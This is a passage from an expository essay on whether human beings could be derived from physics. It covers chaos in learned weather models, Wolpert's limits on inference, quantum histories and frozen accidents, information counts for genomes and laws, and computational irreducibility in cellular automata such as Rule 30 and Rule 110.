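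Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. GraphCast is a poor test of this because it doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. In 2026 Selz and Craig gave six learned models starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models the errors grew too slowly, and in others they grew quickly only because of numerical noise, which sometimes vanished on a different type of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth poorly.

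In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace neural networks' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, did not reproduce the butterfly effect but predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data.

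Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps does so for only 2 days, although its errors grow more realistically. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models forecast well partly because they capture the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions introduce.

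Whether the true limit is two weeks or a month makes little difference to the derivation of human beings, since even one human life lasts about a thousand months.

### Trajectories and averages

Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day in 2060, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The seasons follow from the tilt of the Earth and its path around the sun, so errors in measuring today's clouds don't affect this prediction. Climate describes average weather, and the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its individual trajectories are not.

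For example, Sornette and Osorio (2010) note in *Prediction* that the air in an office contains about 10^25 molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure still follows the gas law closely. When Boekholt and colleagues repeated their three-body simulations with much greater precision, a system with the same starting arrangement could last for a very different time before one body escaped, but they found no statistical difference between the two sets of lifetimes.

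Averages can still be hard to predict when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned climate models can closely match the statistics of the simulations they were trained on. However, simple learned models with missing variables mispredict how a system responds to an outside influence, such as the effect of extra carbon dioxide on the climate. A reasoner can safely leave out detail only if it has the right laws for what remains.

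Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to predicting a particular person than to predicting that there will be some species like ours. But averages help only where accidents cancel out, and in evolution a single accident may affect every later generation.

### Could a perfect predictor exist inside the world?

These errors would not arise if measurements were exact and the laws were not chaotic. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that even then, no device inside a universe can answer every question about it correctly.

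Suppose a computer answers a question at noon by turning on a green lamp for "yes" or a red lamp for "no". Each possible state of the world at noon in which the lamp is green evolves under the laws into a state at one o'clock. Let *H* be the set of these later states. The computer is asked whether the world at one o'clock will be outside *H*.

If the lamp turns green, the world will be inside *H*, so "yes" is wrong. If it turns red, the world will be outside *H*, so "no" is wrong. This assumes that two different states never turn into the same later state, which is true in Newton's physics. The question amounts to asking the computer, "Will you answer no?" A faster computer would not help, and neither would including the correct answer in its program.

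The theorem does not prevent a computer from predicting eclipses, or the behaviour of people who never learn what it predicted. Wolpert also proved that for any single question, some possible device would answer it correctly. A second computer could therefore predict the first one's lamp, although there would be some other question that the second could not answer correctly. The theorem does not apply to Laplace's demon if the demon watches from outside the world.

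A computer could simulate the whole universe, including itself. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that this is mathematically possible if computers can calculate everything the laws of physics do and the universe can contain a computer powerful enough to run any program. But the simulation would run more slowly than the universe, so it would simulate each event only after it had happened.

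## Do the laws of physics fix which history occurred?

Even a computer powerful enough to simulate the whole universe would need a starting state as well as the laws. The laws determine how each state turns into the next, and they apply equally well to a solar system with eight planets and to one with three.

In *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, the physicist James Hartle treats a theory as a way to shorten a description. A table of the planets' positions over the last hundred years would be very long. Newton's theory replaces it with two much shorter texts, one for the laws and one for the planets' positions and velocities at a single time. For Laplace's demon, the second text would list the position and velocity of every particle in the universe, making it vastly longer than any treatise on mechanics.

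Cosmologists hope to find a simple law for the starting state too. The radiation left over from about 300,000 years after the big bang varies in temperature across the sky by only tens of millionths of a degree, which suggests that the early universe was simple. Galaxies, stars and planets grew from these slight differences. But Hartle argues that in Newton's physics the starting state would have to encode all the complexity of the present, so no simple law could describe it. This is slightly too strong, because a short program can produce the digits of pi, which look random, and a simple starting state might likewise produce a present that only looks complicated. However, nobody has any evidence that a short program could produce the particular facts of our world.

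### Probabilities for histories

In quantum mechanics, a complicated present can grow from a simple start because new facts may arise along the way. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (Gell-Mann and Hartle 2018, first presented in 1989) lists three things that every prediction requires: the laws of particles, the initial quantum state of the universe, and information about our specific history. Information about our history is necessary because the laws and the initial state give only probabilities. For example, before a radioactive nucleus emits a particle, all directions of emission are equally likely.

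Some histories don't have probabilities. If an electron can reach a detector through either of two slits, the two paths interfere, and the chance that it arrives at a given point is not the sum of the chances for each slit. Probabilities apply only to histories that have stopped interfering, which physicists call decohered. Large objects decohere almost immediately. Hartle's example is a millimetre-sized grain of dust in deep space, which about 10^11 photons from the early universe strike every second. If the grain could be in either of two places a millimetre apart, the photons end the interference between the two possibilities within about a nanosecond. We can therefore sensibly ask how probable it was that an animal would be born or that an asteroid would hit a planet.

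Few of the probabilities given by the laws and the initial state are close to zero or one. When Gell-Mann asked Hartle why he wasn't rich if he knew the wave function of the universe, Hartle answered that the laws and the initial state might predict that the universe looks much the same in every direction, but would predict almost nothing about the New York stock market. They don't give the actual orbit of Mars any significant probability either, but they predict it almost with certainty once we add a few observations of Mars.

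### Frozen accidents

Most chance events make little difference to anything later. Murray Gell-Mann (1996), in *Plectics*, calls the few whose consequences spread and last "frozen accidents". Henry VIII became king of England because his older brother Arthur died, and every coin, charter and history book with Henry's name on it goes back to that death. Until such an accident happens, the chance that it might makes the future harder to predict. Gell-Mann (2001) points out in *Simplicity and Complexity* that afterwards it can be a source of regularity. Someone who digs up one of Henry's coins can expect to find more, although nobody could have derived Henry's reign from physics.

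According to the website Farnam Street, Gell-Mann took the idea from Francis Crick, who thought the genetic code might be an accident. The code determines which amino acid a cell adds to a protein for each three-letter word of DNA. Once thousands of proteins depended on it, a change to the code would have altered most of them at once and probably killed the cell, so the code stayed as it was.

Gell-Mann's biological example is handedness. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth uses right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids. Some theorists tried to explain this by the weak nuclear force, which treats left and right differently, but Gell-Mann knew of no attempt that had succeeded in forty years. If the choice was an accident, life could equally well have used left-handed sugars and right-handed amino acids.

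Hartle (2019), in *How Nature is Conformable to Herself*, imagines dropping a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook. All three fall with about the same acceleration, which follows from the laws of gravity. Most of what cats have in common comes from accidents of their evolution, not from any such law. Gell-Mann concludes that reducing biology to particle physics requires this historical information, even in principle. His claim is weaker than strong emergence because it adds only facts about the past to physics.

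### Accidents in human ancestry

Some of these accidents happened to single molecules. About 5 million years ago, a copying error duplicated part of a gene called ARHGAP11A in one of our ancestors. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the new gene, ARHGAP11B, probably did nothing to enlarge the brain at first. Most likely some time later, one letter of its DNA changed from C to G. As a result, cells cut 55 letters out of the gene's messenger RNA before making the protein, and the altered protein makes certain brain cells multiply.

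*Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes tests of the gene in small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. Adding the gene to chimpanzee tissue doubled the number of basal progenitors, cells that help build the brain's outer layer. Blocking its protein in human tissue reduced their number to the chimpanzee level. This one letter of DNA seems to have mattered a great deal, although the tests did not use whole brains and other genes also helped make human brains large.

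Nobody knows what changed it. It could have been radiation, a reactive molecule or a copying mistake. All three depend on the movements of individual molecules, which quantum uncertainty makes unpredictable almost immediately.

When DNA is copied, G normally pairs with C and A with T, but G can pair with T if a proton in one of the letters moves. The proton can move by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets it cross an energy barrier it lacks the energy to climb. *Quantum Tunnelling Effects in the Guanine-Thymine Wobble Misincorporation via Tautomerism* (Slocombe, Winokan and colleagues, 2022) calculates that a short-lived arrangement inside the copying enzyme speeds up this transfer a hundredfold, and its predicted error rates agree well with experiments. A G–T mistake can't turn C into G, so something else must have caused that change in ARHGAP11B. *The influence of base pair tautomerism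 on single point mutations* cautions that the frequency of each type of copying error is uncertain. But if tunnelling causes even some mutations, physics gives only probabilities for which ones occur.

A rough estimate suggests that the mutation was far from inevitable, although a different one might have had a similar effect. Suppose that each letter of DNA has a one in 100 million chance of changing in each generation, and a third of that chance of changing to one particular letter. A population of 10,000 carries 20,000 copies of the gene, so the change from C to G would occur about once in 15,000 generations, or every 375,000 years. But even a mutation that gives its carriers one percent more offspring dies out by chance about 98 times in 100. If the mutation had not happened when it did, the expected wait for the same one to occur and spread would therefore have been almost 19 million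 years.

The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was an accident on a much larger scale. It was about 10 kilometres across, and the impact killed all the dinosaurs except some birds. Mammals, most of which had been small, then evolved to live in many of the ways dinosaurs had.

The Earth travels its own diameter along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrived a quarter of an hour earlier or later could have missed. Asteroids that cross the orbits of planets typically have Lyapunov times of around a century. At that rate, an error the width of a proton grows to the diameter of the Earth in about 5,000 years. The quantum uncertainty in the position of something so heavy is much smaller than a proton, but starting with that smaller error adds only about a thousand years. Nobody could have predicted the impact a million years ahead, even with the best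 starting measurements that quantum mechanics allows.

The location of the impact may have mattered too. Kunio Kaiho and Naga Oshima estimated in 2017 that only about 13 percent of the Earth's surface had enough oil and other organic matter in its rocks for the soot from an impact to cause a mass extinction. If they are right, an impact a few hours later, when the Earth had rotated further, might have left most of the dinosaurs alive.

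### Could the whole universe be simple?

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, suggests that the parts of a world full of accidents may contain a huge amount of information even though the whole contains little. He measures the information in something by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A billion zeros contain very little, because a short program can print them. A billion random zeros and ones contain about a billion bits, because no program does much better than listing them.

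By this measure, a collection can contain less information than one of its members. A few words describe the set of all numbers between 0 and 1, but a typical number in that range has endless digits with no pattern, so no finite program can produce it.

In Tegmark's physical example, an experimenter called Angélica measures the spins of *n* silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. She writes 1 for up and 0 for down, so with four atoms she might write 1001. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which grew out of Hugh Everett's work in 1957, every possible result occurs, and a different Angélica sees each one. A description of the experiment is enough to describe all the results together, but specifying what one Angélica wrote usually takes about *n* bits.

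He then applies this to the universe. Suppose that its quantum state soon after the big bang was simple. The uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly smooth universe, so this state combined many arrangements of matter that differed very slightly. Gravity amplified the differences, until the Earth formed in one place in some histories and a metre further north in others. Decoherence prevents the inhabitants of one history from seeing the rest. The whole remains as simple as it was at the start, since a program that contains the starting state and the laws can calculate everything that follows. (The program may take an absurdly long time to run, but only its length counts.)

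Tegmark assumes the simple starting state, and admits that his argument fails if measurements really do select one result and discard the others. Each spin Angélica measures would then add one bit of information to the universe. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a critical reply, criticizes the word "information" as vague, and uses "apparent information" for what the inhabitants of a single history perceive. Anyone who wants to know what is on a particular Angélica's piece of paper still needs the *n* bits.

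### Which history is ours?

On the many-worlds interpretation, the laws and a simple starting state generate every history, including ours. This is not enough to derive human beings from physics, because the same calculation also generates histories in which the asteroid missed or the Earth never formed, and it doesn't identify which history is ours.

Gell-Mann divides the description of a thing into the set it belongs to and its address within that set. If the set is large, the address can be very long. For example, one sentence can describe a library of every possible book a million letters long, but the library holds so many books that a catalogue number for one of them, written in letters, would have to be about as long as the book itself.

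Chalmers and Jackson added a "you are here" mark to their list of physical truths. The mark added little because the list already described everything in one world. If the physical truths instead cover all histories equally, the mark would have to supply almost everything specific to our history.

Under many worlds, the missing information is therefore which branch the observer is in. If measurements instead have single random results, the missing information is in those results. In David Bohm's interpretation, where particles always have exact positions, it is in their starting positions. In all three cases, a reasoner who knows only the laws can't tell whether the asteroid hit. It could observe its surroundings and look for a simple universe that matches them, but then the observations would supply the missing information.

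The claim that humans exist in some history is also not very informative, because almost anything physics allows exists in some history. We would like to know how probable creatures like us are.

### Counting the bits

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the uncompressed sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Specialised compression programs can reduce this by only about a fifth. People sometimes suggest that the laws of physics would fit into a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Even if they took 5,000 bits, the uncompressed genome would be more than a million times longer.

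There are fewer than 2^5,001 programs of at most 5,000 bits, but 2^6,200,000,000 possible sequences as long as the genome. So almost none of these sequences has a description as short as the laws. Ours could be an exception, but that is very unlikely, because billions of chance mutations shaped it.

The count does not measure how much information it takes to make a human being. Much of the genome could change with little effect. If only a tenth of it matters, 620 million bits remain, still over 100,000 times as many as the laws contain. Natural selection also favours sequences that work, so a reasoner might predict some of what those sequences do from physics and chemistry. The count also does not measure how much calculation a derivation would need.

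Much less information is missing once we have measured another human. In 2009, Scott Christley and colleagues compressed James Watson's genome to about 4 megabytes by recording only how it differed from a standard human genome.

Estimates for the laws depend much more on how we write them down. Let *K*_A(*x*) be the length of the shortest program for *x* in a programming language A, and *K*_B(*x*) the length in another language, B. Then

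*K*_A(*x*) ≤ *K*_B(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of a program in A that translates from B. This length is the same whatever *x* is. If the translator takes 100,000 bits, it hardly affects a figure of 6.2 billion, but it is 200 times as long as a 500-bit description of the laws. We could even invent a language in which a single symbol stands for all of known physics. The laws would then look extremely short, because we had put them into the language.

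The constants of nature cause a similar problem. The Standard Model of particle physics contains about 25 numbers that physicists have to measure. Ten decimal digits take about 33 bits, so recording all 25 numbers to that accuracy takes roughly 830 bits, not counting the equations. Greater accuracy would take more bits, and nobody knows whether a deeper theory would make these numbers unnecessary. The laws may well be short, but a figure such as 500 bits means little unless we also know the language used to describe the laws and the accuracy of the constants.

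### What chance leaves predictable

The laws of physics do not fix which history occurred, so a reasoner can't derive details such as the human genome or the date of the impact from the laws alone.

Kinds of outcomes can be easier to predict than particular outcomes, because many possible histories can share a feature. Hartle suggests that birds may have been likely to emerge, but carrier pigeons very unlikely. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of digits Angélica will write after measuring a million atoms, but about half of them will almost certainly be ones. Similarly, a reasoner might be able to show that life tends to use amino acids of only one handedness, even if chance decides which. Objects as large as the dinosaur-killing asteroid hit the Earth roughly once every 100 million years, so the reasoner could also expect any long history of life here to include a few such disasters.

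But an accident can also decide whether a whole kind of organism appears. If large-brained animals could evolve only after the dinosaurs were gone, a species that uses language may be rare among the possible histories of the Earth. If large brains could have evolved in many ways, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs affected only which animals evolved them first. Gell-Mann left a similar question open in 1996, writing that we did not know whether the biochemistry of life on Earth was nearly the only one possible or one of many.

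## What is computational irreducibility, and what has been proved about it?

Someone who knows a system's laws and its exact starting state may still have to work through its whole history to find out what it does. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a system computationally irreducible when this is necessary. He arrived at the idea by studying cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam had invented in the 1940s.

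The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour these three cells, and a rule assigns black or white to each of them, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

### Running Rule 30 by hand

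Rule 30 determines the color of a new cell from the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Here are the first five rows starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `000010000` | 1 |
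| 2 | `000111000` | 1 |
| 3 | `001100100` | 0 |
| 4 | `011011110` | 1 |
| 5 | `110010001` | 1 |

The middle cell of row 3 has three black cells above it, so both statements are true and it is white. In row 4, only the first statement is true of the middle cell, so it is black. The middle column begins 1101110011 and looks like a series of coin tosses, although chance plays no part in it. The pattern widens by two cells in every row, so reaching row *n* takes about *n*² updates, or a trillion for the millionth row.

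Some rules have a shortcut. Rule 150 makes a new cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, gives a formula for the column next to the middle one: a cell is black if its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which ends in six zeros, so these twenty digits are enough to show that the cell in the millionth row is white, without performing a trillion updates.

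The two rules are almost the same. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the three cells above, from left to right. To find the new cell, we calculate one of these sums and take the remainder after dividing by 2:

Rule 150: *p* + *q* + *r*

Rule 30: *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*

The extra *qr* is enough to defeat every shortcut that anyone has tried.

Like Rule 150, the motion of a single planet around a star can be predicted with a shortcut. Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that a formula gives the planet's position at any future time, without tracing the orbits in between. He thinks almost all the great successes of theoretical science were shortcuts of this sort.

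### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) argued that such shortcuts may be the exception. Predicting a system faster than it runs requires a computer capable of more sophisticated calculations than the system. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can run any program. Examples include electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard balls with obstacles. If a machine could always outrun such a system, the system could imitate that machine and so outrun itself, which is impossible.

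This argument is loose, since imitation takes time too, but a similar theorem has been proved. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, start from the known result that a computer can solve more problems if it has slightly more time. For example, some problems take more than about *n*² steps but no more than about *n*² log² *n*. They conclude that nobody can speed up a universal computer across all its programs by more than a factor of about log² *n*.

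The theorem covers all programs together, and many of them are easy to predict, such as one that prints zeros forever. Wolfram knew that it did not show hard problems to be common in nature. He called the known ways of building computers out of physical systems "arcane", and wrote that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in such systems. His thesis, which he offered as a suggestion, is that they are common. He described four of seven automaton patterns in his paper as probably irreducible.

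In 2002 Wolfram proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, the computations in a brain or a supercomputer would be no more sophisticated than those in the weather, and neither could systematically predict the weather with less computation than the weather itself performs.

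This principle is also a conjecture. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical essay, notes that Wolfram states the principle only in words, but acknowledges that the same is true of some respected principles in computer science. A more serious difficulty is that equally sophisticated systems can differ greatly in speed. Two universal computers can solve the same problems, yet one may need *n*² steps where the other needs *n*. When *n* is a million, the first takes a million times as many steps.

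Complicated behaviour is not a reliable sign of irreducibility either. Wolfram's example is the successive powers of 3 written in base 6. Their digits follow the rule of a cellular automaton, and the pattern looks complex. But we can reach the millionth power with 25 multiplications instead of a million, mostly by squaring (3 to the power 8 is the square of 3 to the power 4, for example). Someone who saw the digits only as cells in six colours might never think of multiplication.

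### A formal definition

Wolfram first defined computational irreducibility as the impossibility of reaching step *n* without going through all the earlier steps. Taken literally, this is too strict. A program could compute every step with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. Such a program would save no work, even though it would never pass through the automaton's own states.

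Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for such detours. Let *f*(*n*) be the outcome after *n* steps, such as the colour of Rule 30's middle cell in row *n*. The definition has three parts.

1. An enumerating program takes any *n* and works out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, in order, up to *f*(*n*). It is efficient if no other enumerating program is faster by more than a constant factor. Call the time it takes *T*(*n*).
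2. A program approximates the enumeration if it produces a series of results on the way to its answer, and a second program can quickly turn the first result into *f*(1), the next into *f*(2), and so on. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the efficient program's average time per step.
3. The function *f* is computationally irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* approximates the enumeration.

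Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than the efficient enumerating program, apart from a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes such a function produces intermediate results close to *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on. The program can be altered to convert each of these results into the true value and write it down, which adds a negligible amount of time in total. The altered program enumerates the function, so it cannot be faster than the efficient one, and the original program takes almost as long as the altered one.

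The definition has to cover every *n* because, for any single case, the fastest program simply prints the answer. The history of life on Earth is a single case, so strictly speaking it is neither reducible nor irreducible. The general problem of predicting such histories over any length of time might be irreducible.

We don't know whether the theorem applies to anything. Zwirn and Delahaye suggested six possible examples: the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials, the prime numbers, the logistic map, Rule 30 and Rule 110. At least three of these have shortcuts. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) explains that a program can skip many of the intermediate powers or factorials. For instance, we can find 100 factorial by multiplying the product of the numbers from 1 to 50 by the product of those from 51 to 100, without calculating 99 factorial. Mathematicians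 can also count the primes below a given number without listing them, which gives a shortcut to the *n*th prime.

The logistic map is the Freshman's law for the fish pond, 4*r*(1 − *r*). If the pond starts at *r* = sin²(θ), then after *n* weeks it is at

*r* = sin²(2^*n* × θ)

With this formula, we can calculate a rounded answer for any week without working through the earlier ones, although we need to know θ to about *n* binary digits. The pond is chaotic, so chaos does not imply irreducibility.

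Nobody has proved that Rule 30 or Rule 110 is computationally irreducible. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that it is an open mathematical problem whether any function is computationally irreducible in this formal sense.

### What we know about Rule 110

Rule 110 makes a new cell white if the three cells above it are all white, all black, or black only on the left. Otherwise the new cell is black. Small structures move across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110 is universal, because we can arrange these structures so that their collisions carry out any computation.

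Cook's method was extremely slow, so it left open the possibility that Rule 110 is easy to predict over the times that matter. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods closed most of this gap in 2006 by proving that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The prediction problem is to find the colour of one cell after *t* steps, given the starting row and *t*. Any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into this form with little extra work. If a parallel computer with a reasonable number of processors could always solve the prediction problem in a time that grew only as a power of log *t*, it could do the same for all those other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out. Even if they are right, a smaller saving might exist, such as *t*^1.5 steps instead of *t*².

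Universality may arise easily. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduced Rule 110 by alternating three simpler rules along the row. Each is trivial by itself and symmetric between left and right. More than 90 percent of random starting rows settled into Rule 110's behaviour. This makes it more plausible that nature contains universal computers that nobody designed. But a universal computer with a random starting state need not be calculating anything hard, just as a laptop running random instructions will usually crash.

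### The Rule 30 prizes

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal. It has none of the movable structures from which Cook built his computer. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about its middle column. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page from Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an amateur project on the problem.

One prize is for deciding whether the column ever starts to repeat. It does not in the first billion rows. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both repeat. Her proof uses the fact that, in Rule 30, a cell, its right-hand neighbour and the cell below it determine its left-hand neighbour. Two adjacent repeating columns would therefore force everything to their left to repeat, which is impossible when the pattern grows from a single black cell.

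Condrey (2026) shows in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can become permanently black or permanently white if the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. The middle cell can stay black forever only if every second cell to its left is black in the starting row, which would require infinitely many black cells. Jen's work had already ruled out a column that stays black. If the starting black cells all lie within *w* places of the middle, the middle cell can keep its starting colour for at most *w* + 2 rows. The proof does not cover columns that alternate between black and white or repeat a longer cycle.

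Another prize is for deciding whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that each cell is equally likely to be black or white if the starting row is random. The new cell is the remainder when *p* plus something else is divided by 2, and this remainder is a fair coin toss if *p* is. However, Wolfram's question is about a starting row with one black cell, which is not random, so the proof does not answer it.

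The last prize, which bears most directly on irreducibility, is for deciding whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. Rule 150's formula needs only about as many steps as *n* has binary digits, which for a billion is 30. A device that reads those digits from right to left could apply the formula with four internal states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that any such device for Rule 30's middle column would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes only very simple shortcuts of one type.

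A proof that finding the *n*th cell takes at least *n* steps would not show that Rule 30 is fully irreducible. Running the rule directly to reach that cell takes about *n*² updates, so a method that took *n*^1.5 steps would be a large shortcut without contradicting the proof. Wolfram expects that some method takes fewer than *n*² steps.

### Shortcuts in irregular patterns

Even universal automata often allow enormous shortcuts from particular starting states. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, which is universal and is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Zwirn notes that no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

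In 1984, Bill Gosper published a method, now called Hashlife, that speeds up the simulation of many patterns by reusing earlier results. An influence can travel only one cell per step, so a block of 8 by 8 cells completely determines its inner 4 by 4 square two steps later. Hashlife stores this result and looks it up whenever the same block appears again. It then combines blocks into larger ones, and each doubling of the width doubles the number of steps it can jump. After thirty doublings, a single jump covers about two billion steps. The computer scientist John Regehr, quoted in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, says the method starts slowly and then suddenly accelerates exponentially as its store fills.

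*More complicated rules*, a note in *A New Kind of Science*, explains that such methods save work only if some large blocks are common enough. Copies of a protein in a living cell are alike, but their surroundings almost never match atom for atom, so exact reuse would seldom help there.

An irregular process can also become simple later. Langton's ant walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and steps forward. From an all-white grid, it wanders with no obvious pattern for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight path by repeating the same 104 steps for ever. We can then use simple arithmetic to work out where it will be after a trillion steps. But people discovered the repeating pattern only by simulating the ant, and nobody has proved that it builds such a path from every finite starting pattern.

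Rule 30 also has orderly parts. Every diagonal line of cells parallel to the pattern's right-hand edge repeats with a period that is a power of 2. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler reports that the 54th diagonal repeats every 4,194,304 rows. The middle column keeps crossing diagonals farther from the edge, so this order doesn't help to predict it. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some other automata that look irreducible have predictable large-scale behaviour.

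### Representation and speed

Whether a process looks irreducible may depend on how we describe it. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with an easy shortcut and translated it into an equivalent process that appeared to have none. They acknowledged that a translation revealing a shortcut in one of Wolfram's automata would be more conclusive. But if translating between two descriptions takes little computation, a shortcut in one also works in the other, because we can translate, jump ahead and translate back. The example mainly shows that shortcuts are easy to hide, which is a good reason to doubt claims that none exists.

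The number of steps depends on the machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To check whether a word of *n* letters reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape has to go back and forth and takes about *n*² steps, while a machine with two tapes takes about *n*. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that if the best one-tape machine for a task takes *n*² steps, no number of extra tapes will bring this below about *n*.

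Computational irreducibility limits how far the number of steps in a prediction can be reduced, but not how fast a computer can carry them out. A computer can simulate five billion years of the planets' motion step by step because it calculates each step much faster than the planets move. Similarly, a fast enough computer could predict an irreducible process by simulating each step before it happens. This would be much harder for a process such as life, in which vast numbers of molecules move at once and each step takes a tiny fraction of a second.

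### Can neural networks find the shortcuts?

Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), tested whether machine learning can predict an automaton's behavior without running it. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable parameters on 32 million histories of one automaton, each 64 cells wide, then gave it the beginnings of other histories to continue. It predicted the simple parts well. In the complicated parts it was often vaguely right but missed the details, and longer training helped only a little. In 2019 he had also tried, without success, to find a network that could predict Rule 30's middle column.

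Wolfram regards irreducibility as a firm limit on what AI can do in science. His experiment is weak evidence for this. The network was tiny by current standards, and 32 million histories are very few compared with the 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible starting rows. More importantly, the network may have failed for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. One or two layers can carry out one step of a simple rule, so 59 layers were enough to simulate dozens of steps directly. The network did not learn to do this, so its failure may be due to its training and is weak evidence about whether a shortcut exists.

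A better test would be whether a system can find the shortcut in an automaton where one is known but well hidden, such as the automaton that generates the powers of 3 in base 6. Success on Rule 30 would be even more informative, because a method that provably gave the *n*th cell in much less than *n* steps would answer the last of Wolfram's questions. If a particular system failed to find such a method, one might still exist.

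### Weak emergence

The philosophical idea of weak emergence closely matches irreducibility. In 1997 Mark Bedau defined a large-scale feature of a system as weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts, their laws and any outside influences, but only by simulation. The Game of Life contains many likely examples. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, grows and changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules and the five cells determine this number, but nobody knows how to find it without running the pattern.

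Bedau's definition needs no new forces and no facts beyond the physical ones, so Broad's archangel could derive everything that is weakly emergent. But showing that something can be derived "only by simulation" means proving that no shortcut exists, which is as hard as proving irreducibility. The pressure of a gas, for example, is not weakly emergent, because we can calculate it without following the molecules, but it might have seemed weakly emergent before anyone knew how to do that.

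Zwirn distinguishes irreducibility from the surprise people feel at emergent behaviour. A being that could run through several thousand steps in its head would see at once where Langton's ant was going, and would not be surprised. But it would still have to go through the steps, and longer processes would surprise it as they do us.

Zwirn and Delahaye speculated that if the process that led from lifeless matter to life is irreducible, nobody can understand life, because understanding means being able to predict or at least anticipate the outcome. That standard is too strict. We understand why animals that live in dark caves often lose their eyesight, even though we can't replay the history of any cave. Irreducibility would rule out a shortcut to one particular outcome, but there might still be shortcuts to some of its general features. If there were none for the features of interest, a reasoner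 would have to simulate whole histories. To learn how often creatures like us appear, it would have to simulate a great many, each from a different starting state.

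## Does nature solve problems that are hard for computers?

Nobody has proved that any process in nature is computationally irreducible. But computer scientists have another way to measure difficulty, and have used it to prove results about magnets, proteins and electrons. One apparent paradox is that a protein folds into its working shape in seconds, yet finding the lowest-energy shape, at least in simplified models, belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If matter really solved such problems quickly, a reasoner with a computer could not keep up with it.

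### P, NP and NP-hard

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose we want to connect 50 towns with less than 1,000 kilometres of road, and the roads may meet in open country. If someone shows us a plan, we can add up the lengths in a moment, but finding a plan may take far longer. (If roads could meet only in towns, the problem would be easy.)

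A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for solving every problem in NP. NP-hard problems that are in NP are called NP-complete. We can prove that a new problem is NP-hard by finding a fast way to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer.

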